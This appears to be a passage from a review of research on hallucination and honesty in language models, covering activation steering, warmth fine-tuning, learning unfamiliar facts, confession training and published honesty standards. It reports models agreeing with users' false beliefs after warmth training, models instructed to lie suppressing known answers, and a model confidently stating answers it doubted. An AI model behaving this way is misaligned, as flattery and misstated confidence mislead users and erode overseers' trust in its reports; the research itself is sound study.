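Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation vector over each set of answers. Adding *v* while the model writes makes it invent more facts, and subtracting *v* makes it invent fewer. This suggests that the tendency to invent facts can be adjusted separately from knowledge. But subtracting enough of *v* also lowered the models' scores on a general test of knowledge. Training data could also change several traits at once. For instance, examples with mathematical mistakes could make a model more likely to invent facts.

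The researchers reduced these side effects by adding the unwanted direction during training, which lessened the pressure on the weights to shift that way. This preserved more of the models' general ability. The side effects therefore seem to come at least partly from a crude method. They show that hallucination shares some mechanisms with other behaviour, but not that a model has to lose knowledge to stop making things up.

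Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, trained five models to reply more warmly and then asked them factual and medical questions. Error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. A developer might easily cause these side effects by accident. Training the models to be cold did not have these effects.

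The warm models kept most of their ability on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They probably still had the facts but had become less likely to state them to someone who might not welcome them. This suggests that it is hard to adjust one trait without affecting others. But truthfulness changed much more than knowledge did, which fits the view that the two can change separately.

An older result concerns the opposite change, in which a model gains knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 on mixtures of facts it could already recall and facts it could not. It learned the unfamiliar facts slowly, and the more of them it learned, the more errors it made on questions it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage.

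One explanation is that training a model to give answers it does not know also teaches it to guess. Kang, Wallace and colleagues tested a related idea, also in 2024, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that models respond to unfamiliar questions much as they were trained to respond to unfamiliar examples. Models trained to answer those examples with "I don't know" tended to give the same reply to new questions they could not answer. So teaching a model facts can change how it reports what it knows, but developers have some control over which habit it learns.

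Current models that know more are not always better at avoiding false answers. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 knew more than any other model on Artificial Analysis' factual test but ranked 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it did not know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model was more accurate than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but invented facts slightly more often.

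### Errors the model does not notice

The main objection to relying on honesty is that a model can report only the errors it is aware of. Consistent with this, Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess to breaking an instruction through confusion than to breaking one on purpose.

The way confession training rewards such reports makes the problem worse for facts. Its practical advantage is that the judge does not need to know the right answers. But if a model believes that Obama was born in Chicago, an honest confession will state that it answered correctly, just as a patient who confabulates will honestly report a false memory as true. A judge that does not know the answer is wrong will reward the confession, and one that does know would be grading the model's knowledge.

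A simple calculation shows how far honesty can go without better monitoring. Let *k* be the share of questions on which a model's belief is true, and *h* the share on which it states its belief. If its lies are never true by accident, and *h* is the same for true and false beliefs, then

$$\text{share of true statements} = k \times h.$$

With *k* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.7, 56% of the model's statements are true. Perfect honesty raises this to 80%, but the other 20% are still false, even though they are not lies. In the weight-editing experiment, correct answers could rise from 32% to 92% only because the model already had the information to answer nearly all the questions and the instruction to lie had suppressed the correct answers. On questions about obscure people, where *k* is low and the model is under no pressure to lie, the same edit would recover few correct answers.

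Honesty can improve accuracy more if the model also reports its doubts. Suppose it has some sign that it may be wrong on half of its false beliefs and on none of its true ones. If it abstains whenever it has that sign, it makes 80 true statements and 10 false ones per 100 questions, which raises the accuracy of its statements to 89%. In practice, such signs also appear on some true beliefs, so the model would withhold some true answers too.

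Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. The model's monitoring had at least partly worked, but its report did not reflect the doubt. Honesty training is the right remedy for such errors. Associated errors look much like correct answers inside the model, so there may be hardly any doubt to report.

### What developers ask of their models

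The two companies whose models appear most often in this work have published standards for honesty. Anthropic's constitution, issued in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It asks Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and rules out even white lies. These rules don't apply to performances, such as a role in a story or a persuasive essay requested by a user. MASK leaves out obvious fiction but includes requests to write disinformation or to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, so what counts as a lie may differ between the test and the constitution.

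OpenAI's Model Spec tells the company's models not to mislead users with deliberate falsehoods, or with omissions or technically true statements that create a false impression.

By either standard, a model that sincerely believes "Chicago" and says so has made a mistake but has not lied. Both companies ask for more. Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to take responsibility for its mistakes. The Model Spec ranks responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. A model can avoid deliberate falsehoods through honesty alone, but to follow that ranking it also has to know when it is likely to be wrong.
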